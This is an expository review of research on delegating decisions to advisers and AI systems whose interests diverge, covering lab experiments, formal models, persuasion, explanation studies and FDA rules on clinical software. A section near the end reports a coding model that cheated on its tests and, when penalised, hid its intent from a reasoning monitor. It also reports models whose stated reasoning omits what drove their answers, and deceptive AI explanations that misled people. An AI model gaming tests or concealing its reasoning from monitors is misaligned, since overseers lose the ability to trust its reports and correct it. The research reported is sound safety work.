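*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment with 466 subjects at the University of Amsterdam. In each round, a worker knew which of four situations had arisen and a manager did not. One of three projects, A, B or C, had to be chosen. In three of the situations, the same project was best for both of them. In the fourth, A was best for the manager and C for the worker, while B was a compromise. The manager could either ask the worker for a message and then choose, or let the worker choose, possibly after ruling out some projects. Managers knew whether the chance of the fourth situation was 25, 40 or 60 per cent.

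The table gives the manager's expected points if the worker always chooses the allowed project that pays the worker most.

| Chance of conflict | Manager always chooses A | Worker chooses from A, B and C | Worker chooses from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| 40% | 64 | 60 | 70 |
| 60% | 82.7 | 43.3 | 73.3 |

As conflict becomes more likely, the manager should allow the worker less choice, and when the chance reaches 60 per cent, the manager should always choose A. Managers who had to delegate broadly followed this pattern. At a 25 per cent chance of conflict, they allowed all three projects in 66 per cent of cases. At 40 per cent, they most often allowed two. At 60 per cent, they still left the worker a real choice in 58 per cent of cases, although it would have been better not to.

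Workers who had to send a message were nearly always truthful when they and the manager wanted the same thing. In the conflict situation, they admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2 to 12 per cent of cases, depending on how common the conflict was. In most other cases, they claimed to be in one of the situations where both sides wanted B or C.

The messages contained more information than the simplest equilibria predict, especially when conflict was common. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few workers who dislike lying and a few managers who believe what they hear could explain this. Even so, when the chance of conflict was 60 per cent, managers who relied on messages and managers who delegated both earned less than they would have by always choosing A.

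When managers could choose between asking the worker and delegating, they kept the decision in 63 to 71 per cent of cases, with no significant trend as the chance of conflict rose. Keeping it may have been reasonable, since at a 40 per cent chance of conflict managers had gained significantly more from messages than from delegation. The experiment isn't a direct test of Dessein's result, because the worker's bias depended on a situation that the manager couldn't see. The researchers ran the sessions with the lowest and highest chances of conflict in separate waves, the first in 2014.

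*Authority and communication in the laboratory*, by Lai and Lim (2012), compares advice with full delegation more closely. In one game, where honest advice was better for the principal than delegation, principals almost always kept the decision and agents told the truth. In a second game, where theory favoured delegation, many principals still kept the decision. Lai and Lim suggest that these principals expected some agents to reveal useful information anyway.

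### Delegating every decision or only some

The minister knows the head's bias exactly and delegates only one decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when to delegate to an AI system whose beliefs and values are uncertain. It considers the system's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), value alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and reach (the range of actions and problems available to it).

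They start with an agent that shares the principal's values and may differ only in its beliefs. The principal totally trusts the agent if, whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she also expects X to be at least t. In symbols,

E_principal[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. A 2021 paper by Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved that this is exactly the condition under which she would never do better by keeping a decision, whatever the decision was. If a minister learned that an adviser expected a programme to gain at least 0.3 per person but herself still expected only 0.2, she would not totally trust the adviser. There would be some cost between those figures at which she would reject a programme the adviser might adopt.

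Herrmann and colleagues then let the agent's values differ too. Suppose the principal learned exactly what the agent believed and valued. They prove that she can rationally delegate every decision only if she would then never strictly prefer one action to another unless the agent did too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the set of possible actions is rich enough. Roughly, a single disagreement rules out delegating every decision, because those decisions include a choice that depends only on that disagreement.

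Few people want to delegate every decision, and the requirement is much weaker for a limited class of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a principal who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. Someone will offer her a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know x. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. The principal thinks the agent is much too cautious. She believes it is certain to rain if the agent says 60 and certain not to if the agent says 40.

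She can safely delegate this decision whatever x is. If x is 0.5, the agent accepts exactly when it is going to rain. If x is 0.9, the agent always declines, as she would have done without help. But if she heard the agent's forecast of "60 per cent", she would want to pay 0.9 for a certain 1, and the agent would still refuse at that price.

In this example, the agent shares her values and disagrees with her only about probabilities. An adviser's forecast can be more useful than its decision. If x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she gains 0.125 on average by deciding alone, 0.17 by delegating and 0.25 by hearing the forecast and deciding for herself. She can rely on the forecast because the agent, unlike the head of the agency, has no reason to distort it.

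In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have different values. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. If he shared her values, he would leave the box closed after learning that it did not contain 8, and she would get 2.33 on average by delegating to him.

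But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If he values it 4 more, he always opens it and she gets 2. If he values it 3 less, he opens it only when he knows it doesn't contain −5, and she gets 1.83. Her average from delegating is therefore about 1.92, slightly less than she gets alone. Differences in aims matter only when they are large enough to change a decision. If Bob had valued opening the box either 0.5 more or 1 less than Alice did, he would have made the same choices as someone who shared her values, and the difference would have done no harm.

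Access to better options can make up for such differences. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five, including extra ones that are good. If each person is equally likely to face any of the boxes available to them, Alice gets 0.67 on average, while Bob would get her 1.9. Even if he kept 1 for himself each time, she would average 0.9 and still gain from delegating. Herrmann and colleagues add that she could gain from delegating even to someone who was trying to harm her, if his worst option was better for her than her own best one.

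Delegation can also be worse when an AI system has a wider range of options or faces a wider range of situations. It may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or may get into high-stakes automated negotiations that its principal would never have faced. If it encounters much worse problems than the principal would, even a well-aligned system may not be worth delegating to.

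These results assume that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that AI systems based on neural networks may not, since their preferences can be inconsistent or change with the context. They argue that delegating everything to such systems would be even harder to justify. That seems right, but the same problem weakens the case for limited delegation, because the principal can't predict a system's mistakes from its preferences if they keep changing. She could instead delegate repeatedly and learn from the results. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this for low-stakes decisions, but not for those where one failure would do serious harm.

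### Sellers who recommend their own products

A seller who only wants to make a sale can still give useful advice about which product to buy. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who wants at most one. The buyer also has an alternative, whose value only the buyer knows. Each good and the alternative are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer. If the seller names the better good, its expected value is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a good chosen without advice. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits the buyer too, so both want the seller to name the better good, even though the seller wants a sale when the buyer's alternative is worth more.

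This kind of honesty may be fragile. The seller is indifferent between the goods, so a slightly higher commission on one, unknown to the buyer, would make the seller always recommend that one. Wolitzky says it is unclear how well such results hold under small changes like this.

In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev show that a firm with only one product may recommend it to people it doesn't suit, even though customers know the firm's recommendation policy. Suppose the product costs 75 to make. Flexible customers all value it at 90. Picky customers value it at 110 if it suits them and 30 if it doesn't. Both cases are equally likely, and only the firm knows which applies to each picky customer. The firm can't charge the two groups different prices for the product.

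The firm charges 90 so that flexible customers will buy. A picky customer would pay up to 110 for a product that was sure to suit her, so she will still buy at 90 even if some recommendations are bad. The firm recommends the product to every picky customer it suits and to a third of those it doesn't. A recommendation then has a three-quarters chance of being right, so the product is worth 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 30 = 90 to her on average. The firm makes 15 on each bad recommendation, and the customer loses 60.

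These recommendations, like the prosecutor's investigation, meet the obedience condition without being good advice. Peitz and Sobolev mention that this could matter for voice assistants such as Alexa, which typically give one recommendation.

They also find that forbidding inflated recommendations can raise or lower the total gain to the firm and its customers. Suppose the firm has a second, less convenient sales channel that gives no recommendations, and buying there is worth 10 less to customers. If 30 per cent of customers are picky, a ban stops the bad sales, and the total gain rises from 13.5 to 15.75 per customer. If 55 per cent are picky, the firm responds to the ban by charging 110 for the recommended product and sending flexible customers to the inconvenient channel, and the total gain falls from 12.25 to about 11.9.

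### Whether disclosing a conflict helps

Disclosure would change nothing in Peitz and Sobolev's model, because customers already know how often the recommendations are wrong. It could make the minister in the budget example worse off. Suppose b is 0.1 but she believes the head wants the same budget she does. He reports θ + 0.1, capped at 1, and she sets that budget. Her average loss is about 0.009. If someone then tells her about his bias, she stops believing exact figures and he can credibly tell her only whether θ is below or above 0.3, so her average loss rises to 0.031.

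Disclosure helps her when the conflict is large. If b is 0.4, she loses about 0.117 by believing the head, but learning of his bias lets her ignore him and lose only 0.083. The two losses are equal when b is about 0.33. When b is smaller, disclosure helps only if she can respond by delegating within limits instead of discounting what he says. If b is 0.1 and she caps his choice at 0.9, her loss is slightly lower than when she trusted him completely.

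Even people who know about a conflict of interest may not protect themselves against it. The managers in Amsterdam knew that A was the safest choice and that the worker's interests would oppose theirs in 60 per cent of rounds, but they didn't know which rounds. When a message pointed to B, they chose A only 38 per cent of the time.

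## Whether an explanation protects against an adviser with other aims

A manager in the Amsterdam experiment who received a message pointing to project B couldn't check it. An explanation seems safer, because it contains claims that the decision maker can compare with what she knows. Yang and colleagues don't examine this, since their adviser explains honestly, and they leave explainers with other aims to future work.

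A dishonest adviser might not need to say anything false. Suppose the head of an agency wants the government to adopt the programme that harms the middle tenth. The government decides by the average effect, and the programme costs it 0.7 per person, so it should reject the programme. The head reports the line that joins the effects at x = 0 and x = 1, which is flat at +1. The government can repeat both measurements and get the same results. It then adopts the programme and loses 0.2 per person.

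The head misled the government by choosing the method after seeing the effects. If the government had insisted beforehand on a least-squares line for the whole population, the line would have been at +0.5, and the government would have rejected the programme.

### Interpretations that fit better than the truth

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies advisers who can't alter the data, only offer an interpretation of it. The audience adopts an adviser's interpretation if it makes the known facts more probable than the audience's own interpretation does. This is a reasonable test, and statisticians use versions of it, but a false interpretation can pass it.

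In one of their examples, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she thought every probability of success θ from 0 to 1 was equally likely. She correctly assumes that θ was the same for all five companies.

1. On her interpretation, the probability of this exact record is the average of (1 − θ)²θ³ over all values of θ, which is 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. After s successes and f failures, her estimate of the next company's chances is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Here that is 4/7, or 57 per cent.
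2. An adviser who wants her to invest tells her that the entrepreneur's chances changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter. Her estimate would then be 4/5, or 80 per cent.
3. On the adviser's interpretation, the probability of the record is the average of (1 − θ)² times the average of θ³. This is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3 per cent.
4. The false interpretation makes the record five times as probable as the true one does, so she adopts it.

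The adviser's version fits the record better because he could put the break wherever it fit best. The investor already had the true interpretation, but checking the adviser's version against the facts led her to abandon the true one.

Bayes' rule limits how far an adviser can shift someone's belief by interpreting data for her. If an interpretation raises her belief in a claim from p to q, it can't give the data a probability above p/q. This is because q equals p times the probability of the data if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the data, and the probability of the data if the claim is true is at most 1. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of telling someone that a basketball player who has made one free throw is the next LeBron James. If she thought the chance was one in a million, an interpretation that raised it to a half would have to give a successful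 free throw a probability of at most one in 500,000. She knows players make free throws all the time, so she rejects the interpretation.

The limit is much looser when the data were improbable. The investor's own interpretation gave her record a probability of only 1/60, so a rival interpretation could raise some of her beliefs up to sixtyfold and still fit the record as well as hers does. A longer record might not protect her, because any particular long sequence is less probable and the adviser has more places to claim that something changed.

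She would be better protected if she asked how often entrepreneurs' chances change. Suppose she had thought beforehand that this happens to one entrepreneur in ten, and that the change is equally likely to come after any of the first four companies. Weighing all the possibilities by how well they fit, she would put the sixth company's chances at 61 per cent, much closer to 57 than to 80. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's basic model leaves out such prior knowledge, and its audience ignores the fact that the adviser can pick an interpretation after seeing the facts. They report that their main results stay qualitatively the same when audiences average over interpretations or demand a better fit from biased advisers. But the effect can shrink a great deal, as it does in this example.

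An adviser with other aims can also help. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into what the audience would gain by moving from its own interpretation to the true one, and what it would then gain or lose by moving from the true one to the adviser's. The investor had nothing to gain from the first step, but someone whose own interpretation is very poor might end up better off with a slanted one.

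People seem able to test whether an explanation fits the data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen in which subjects were remarkably good at discarding interpretations inconsistent with the data. The paper contrasts naive listeners, who accept any causal story consistent with the facts they have seen, with sophisticated ones, who accept a story only if the data rule out every alternative. The sophisticated standard would have protected the investor, but data on five companies could never have ruled out every alternative, so she would have learned nothing from any adviser, even an honest one.

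### What a short description leaves out

The investor could at least see the whole record. A financial regulator can't take in a lender's entire credit-scoring system if the system combines hundreds of variables, so it has to rely on a summary. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask which kind of summary would best constrain such a lender. In their model, the lender may use any scoring rule, however complex. The regulator sees only a linear regression of the scores on a few variables, and can require the coefficients to take particular values.

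They prove that the lender then gives the regulator exactly the coefficients it asked for, and chooses everything the regression leaves out to suit itself. The description is accurate, but it protects the regulator only if it covers the part of the rule on which the regulator and the lender disagree.

They illustrate this with a manager who scores job applicants for a company. The manager wants to predict performance, while the company also wants to avoid a gap between men and women. The score depends on whether applicants have a degree and whether they have gaps in their work history. Suppose half of applicants have a degree, 30 per cent have gaps, and the two matter about equally for the prediction. Degrees then account for more of the variation in scores, because a characteristic varies most when half of applicants have it. A description meant to capture as much of the variation as possible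 will therefore report how the score treats degrees. But if gaps are more common among women, the manager and the company disagree about how to treat gaps, which the description leaves out, so the manager can penalise gaps as heavily as before.

Blattner and colleagues call a description of this kind agnostic, because it is designed without regard to the conflict of interest. They propose instead a targeted description, which uses the variables that best predict the difference between the adviser's preferred rule and the decision maker's. When the concern is a gap between groups, these are the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to, even if they are poor predictors of who will repay a loan.

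They tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's system used 518 variables, and the regulator's description used five. The table gives results for borrowers whose data was not used in training, when the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85 per cent. The gaps are between non-minority and minority borrowers, in percentage points, and the error is the average squared error in predicting repayment.

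| Scoring rule | Gap in approvals | Gap in average scores | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex rule, no oversight | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex rule, agnostic description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex rule, targeted description | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Five-variable rule set by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

The targeted description almost eliminated the gap in approvals, and the lender's predictions were still better than those of a rule simple enough for the regulator to understand fully. But the agnostic description also removed most of the gap. The two descriptions differed by only 0.6 of a point on average scores, where the simple rule did slightly better than either.

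In a second test, the regulator cared about how well the scores would predict defaults in a stylised recession, in which everyone from a sample of recently rejected applicants defaulted. Both descriptions reduced the prediction error in bad times from 0.178 to about 0.156. Together, the results support supervising a complex system through a short description more strongly than they support targeting. Blattner and colleagues also prove that a fully transparent simple rule is better for the regulator when the disagreement is harder to describe than the regulator's preferred rule.

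A targeted description is possible only if the regulator knows what the disagreement is about. A government that suspects its adviser of caring too little about people who lose from a programme can ask how many lose and how much, instead of the average effect. If it has no idea why the adviser favours the programme, it can't tell which question to ask.

### Whether people notice a false explanation

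None of the advisers so far has falsified the data. An adviser who is willing to invent facts has more freedom to mislead, but the decision maker may notice that the facts are false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do. Its 1,192 American participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them whether each statement was true or false, and they could revise their rating. Half of the participants also saw the system's reasons, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early language model. Participants learned only at the end that about half of the feedback was deceptive.

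In this experiment, a deceptive adviser misled people more when it gave reasons than when it gave only a verdict. When the system called a false headline true without giving a reason, belief in the headline rose by about 0.7 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.3. Calling a true headline false reduced belief by about 1.7 points, and a deceptive explanation reduced it by a further 0.7. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking gave people no significant protection. People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation.

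The deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than the honest ones did. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference may be partly because people's first ratings were often right, which left less for honest feedback to change. The paper also mislabels one trivia example. It counts "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is painted bright orange, as deceptive. This mistake doesn't affect the figures above, which concern headlines.

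Participants did notice bad logic. They believed false headlines less, by about 0.35 points, when the reasons given for the verdict would not have supported it even if those reasons were true. With true headlines, bad logic made no significant difference. The result for false headlines fits the evidence that people can reject an interpretation that contradicts the data in front of them. Both checks compare one part of an explanation with another or with facts people already have, so neither can expose an invented fact in a coherent argument.

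GPT-3 gave a sentence or two of reasons, whereas current systems can argue at length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and had paid time to prepare, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

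The systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than coached debaters.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The researchers did not randomly vary accuracy, so these figures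 don't prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, but they suggest that participants barely screened out false claims in conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes.

Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the accuracy of what listeners heard depended on who had built and instructed the system. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline offers some protection when the decision is far off, as for a voter whose election is a year away, but little when a minister signs a contract the same afternoon.

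### When an AI system explains its own answer

An explanation of an AI system's output can mislead even if all its claims about the world are true, because it may not report what produced the output. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this as a faithful explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater detail did not indicate faithfulness.

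Stated reasoning can still be useful evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a coding system that sometimes cheated on its tests. A second model that read the system's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. The two studies' results probably differ partly because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, whereas cheating on a programming task takes several steps, which the system planned in writing. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the system often went on cheating but stopped mentioning it.

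The companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and the percentages may be different for current ones. The results still suggest that stated reasoning gives good reason to worry if it reveals that a system is pursuing something other than the user's aims, but only weak reassurance if it doesn't.

### When checking works

Some claims are much easier to check than others. Suppose an adviser tells the government that the programme harms nobody. If the government interviews people at random, each interview has a 90 per cent chance of missing the harmed tenth, so the chance of finding no victim is 35 per cent after ten interviews and 4 per cent after thirty. If the programme harmed only one person in 10,000, the government would need about 30,000 interviews for a 95 per cent chance of finding a victim. But if someone tells the government that people with x between 0.45 and 0.55 lose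 4, it can check this by interviewing a few people in that range.

A rival adviser can therefore help even if he is as biased as the first. An opponent of the programme has a strong incentive to look for the harmed group and name it, and the government doesn't have to trust him because it can check what he says.

Rival advisers help much less if they only argue about how to interpret facts that everyone already has. According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, this competition pushes advisers towards interpretations that fit past data too closely. These interpretations make the data look unsurprising, so the audience has little reason to change its mind. The audience is then harder to mislead but also learns less from the data than it should.

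Checking must also be worth the money or effort it takes. If there is a chance q that the advice would cause a loss L, a check that is certain to reveal the problem is worth up to qL. A government that sees the line at +1 and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a hidden loss of 0.2 per person should be willing to spend up to 0.04 per person on finding out. For a whole population, that would pay for far more than thirty interviews. A patient choosing between two drugs might have to read the clinical trials herself to check her doctor's explanation, and then the doctor has saved her little work.

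A decision maker can check recommendations too, by recording how they turn out. Blattner and colleagues discuss such audits and point out that the results often arrive late and that bad choices are hard to distinguish from bad luck. An explanation can reveal a problem before anyone acts, but only if it contains claims she can test without relying on the adviser.

### The US rule on clinical software

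Whether health professionals can check the advice of medical software helps determine whether American law treats it as a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, one of its purposes must be to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

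The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. To meet the last criterion, it recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software arrives at its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. A doctor could use this information to judge whether the studies included people like her patient, which she could not learn from a plausible reason for a single recommendation. But the developer writes the description, so how independently she can review the recommendation depends on her access to the underlying studies.

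Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. For example, the FDA intends to regulate a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but it doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements for one that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

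Software that gives recommendations to patients remains a device no matter how well it explains them, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some such products. Treating software for patients differently makes sense if patients are less able than doctors to assess a validation study. But even for doctors, the criterion is whether the software is meant to let them review the basis of its recommendations, so a product could meet it even if most doctors who use it never look at that basis.

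## What people do with explanations and recommendations in experiments

Researchers can test whether people look at the basis of a recommendation, and whether they choose better when they do. Most of these experiments set a task with a known right answer, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and count how often people answer correctly with different kinds of help. Everyone has the same goal, so the experiments measure how well people use information, but usually not whether a choice suits the person making it.

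### How much an explanation could help

An explanation of a single output can help people only by helping them use information they already have. Guo and colleagues propose three measures of how much it could help. Here R(information) is the expected payoff of an ideal reasoner who has only that information about the case.

- The theoretic value is R(all the data on the case) − R(nothing). This is the most that anyone could gain by telling cases apart instead of making the same choice every time, and it doesn't depend on the explanation.
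- The human-complementary value is R(all the data on the case) − R(people's unaided decisions). It leaves out whatever useful information those decisions already contain.
- The behavioural value is the change in real people's average payoff when researchers give the explanation to some of them at random.

Guo and colleagues use hospital records and chest X-rays to calculate the theoretic value for the biopsy decision described earlier. Not ordering a biopsy has a payoff of 0.5, and an ideal reasoner with all the data would average about 0.12 more, a gain of roughly 25 per cent. If that gain had been close to zero, designing explanations for this decision would have had little point.

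An ideal reasoner who had only an explanation, without the patient's data, would gain much less than 0.12 from any of the four kinds tested, which included LIME, SHAP and similar past cases. A doctor would still have to get most of the benefit from the patient's data, and the explanation could at best help her use it. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but we can learn little about real doctors from this, because the researchers generated the "human" decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiology reports.

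These limits apply to explanations of how inputs relate to outcomes, like those in *Explaining Models*, only if the person already knows the relationship. For example, "avocados are a significant source of fat" doesn't help a dietitian compare two meals, but it does help someone who can see the avocado and doesn't know it is high in fat.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that most influenced an AI system's predictions raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the explanations' benefit may therefore have had little to do with their content.

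The other was an influential 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Participants saw an AI system's confidence in its answer, and some also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the reanalysis, they contained almost nothing that people hadn't already worked out from the review. The experiment is older than today's language models, and its result may apply mainly to tasks that people already do well.

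### People with AI help compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues cite it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, and many of the experiments contributed several.

People with AI help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

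Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. This fits the wider results. When people were better than the system, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 on average. When the system was better, the two together fell short of the system alone by 0.54.

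In the hotel task, participants would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had accepted every answer from the system. They were right 69 per cent of the time, so they must have overruled more right answers than wrong ones. They may also have followed some wrong advice. Researchers often blame disappointing results on this kind of error, called overreliance, but it can't explain why participants did worse than the system.

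In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results. This gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI help did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of 0.35.

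People gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, in experiments where the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign of publication bias. The result doesn't show that explanations caused the larger gains, but it is a good reason to run randomised experiments on explanations from language models.

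### Explanations without recommendations

Both meta-analyses compare systems that explain their output with systems that don't. Neither shows what happens when people get an explanation without a recommendation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this with questions about food. Participants saw two meals and had to say which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre.

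Each participant answered three questions on each of eight nutrition facts, the first alone, the second with some kind of help and the third alone. The improvement from the first question to the second measures how much the help improved their choices, and the improvement from the first to the third measures what they learned. Gajos and Mamykina divide each improvement by the largest improvement possible, so someone who goes from 60 to 80 per cent correct scores 0.5.

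Three experiments each used a different form of AI help. Each also included some questions where participants learned only whether their answer was correct. The table shows the scores on those questions in brackets.

| AI help on the second question | Participants | Improvement with help | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
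| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices, but only the explanation on its own helped them learn more than being told whether they were right. They learned about as much from it as from an explanation given after they answered. A replication supported these conclusions, though the paper gives its sample size as 270 in some places and 300 in others.

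Gajos and Mamykina think people learned because they had to work out for themselves which meal the explanation favoured, a step they could skip when given a recommendation. Asking people to answer before seeing the recommendation didn't solve the problem, perhaps because they then only had to accept or reject it.

The findings support the argument that a minister who hears only "reject" is poorly prepared to judge the next programme. They also suggest that giving her reasons along with the verdict may not help much if, once she has the verdict, she sees no need to think about them.

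The comparison is less direct than it looks in the table. Gajos and Mamykina ran the experiments separately, so they didn't randomly assign participants to get an explanation with or without a recommendation, and no one got a recommendation alone. When participants got only an explanation, green arrows pointed to it instead of to the answer, which may have drawn more attention to it. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanation (0.39) than those who don't (0.26). The researchers measured learning within a test that took a few minutes, so the knowledge may not have lasted.

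The biggest limitation is that the AI system was always right, so following its advice was never a mistake and the experiments couldn't measure overreliance. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) reports a preliminary experiment in simulated stock trading that varied the system's accuracy, with 31 to 41 people in each group. When the system's predictions were right 75 per cent of the time, people did well with the prediction alone, and showing them every explanation made their results slightly worse. When the predictions were no better than chance, people did no better with the prediction alone than with no help, and those who saw every explanation did best.

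Because the groups were so small, this is only weak evidence that explanations matter more when the adviser is unreliable. If they do, the best kind of help depends on how good the advice is, which the decision maker often doesn't know.

Later work adapted the help to the person or the question. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) studied explanations that compare the system's answer with the one the person would probably have given. As its title says, these explanations can improve people's decision-making skills. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested systems that choose a form of help for each question to improve immediate accuracy, learning or both. One of its comparison groups got only explanations.

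### When a recommendation is costly to reject

A recommendation can also change what a decision maker wants. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may expect more blame if the defendant reoffends than if the algorithm had given no advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for rejecting it. The penalty may be an audit, a backlash, or the sharper loss people feel when they have departed from a default.

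Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant costs society 1, and so does releasing one who reoffends. If p is the chance that a defendant will reoffend, the judge should jail him only if p is above

1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge expects to suffer an extra cost of 1 herself if she releases someone who reoffends. She then jails anyone whose p is above

1 / (1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.33.

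If p is 0.4 given everything the judge and the algorithm know, the expected loss to society is 0.4 if she releases the defendant and 0.6 if she jails him. But her own expected loss from releasing him is 0.8, so she jails him. She understands the risk correctly and still makes the wrong choice for society. An explanation of the risk wouldn't change her choice unless it also protected her from blame.

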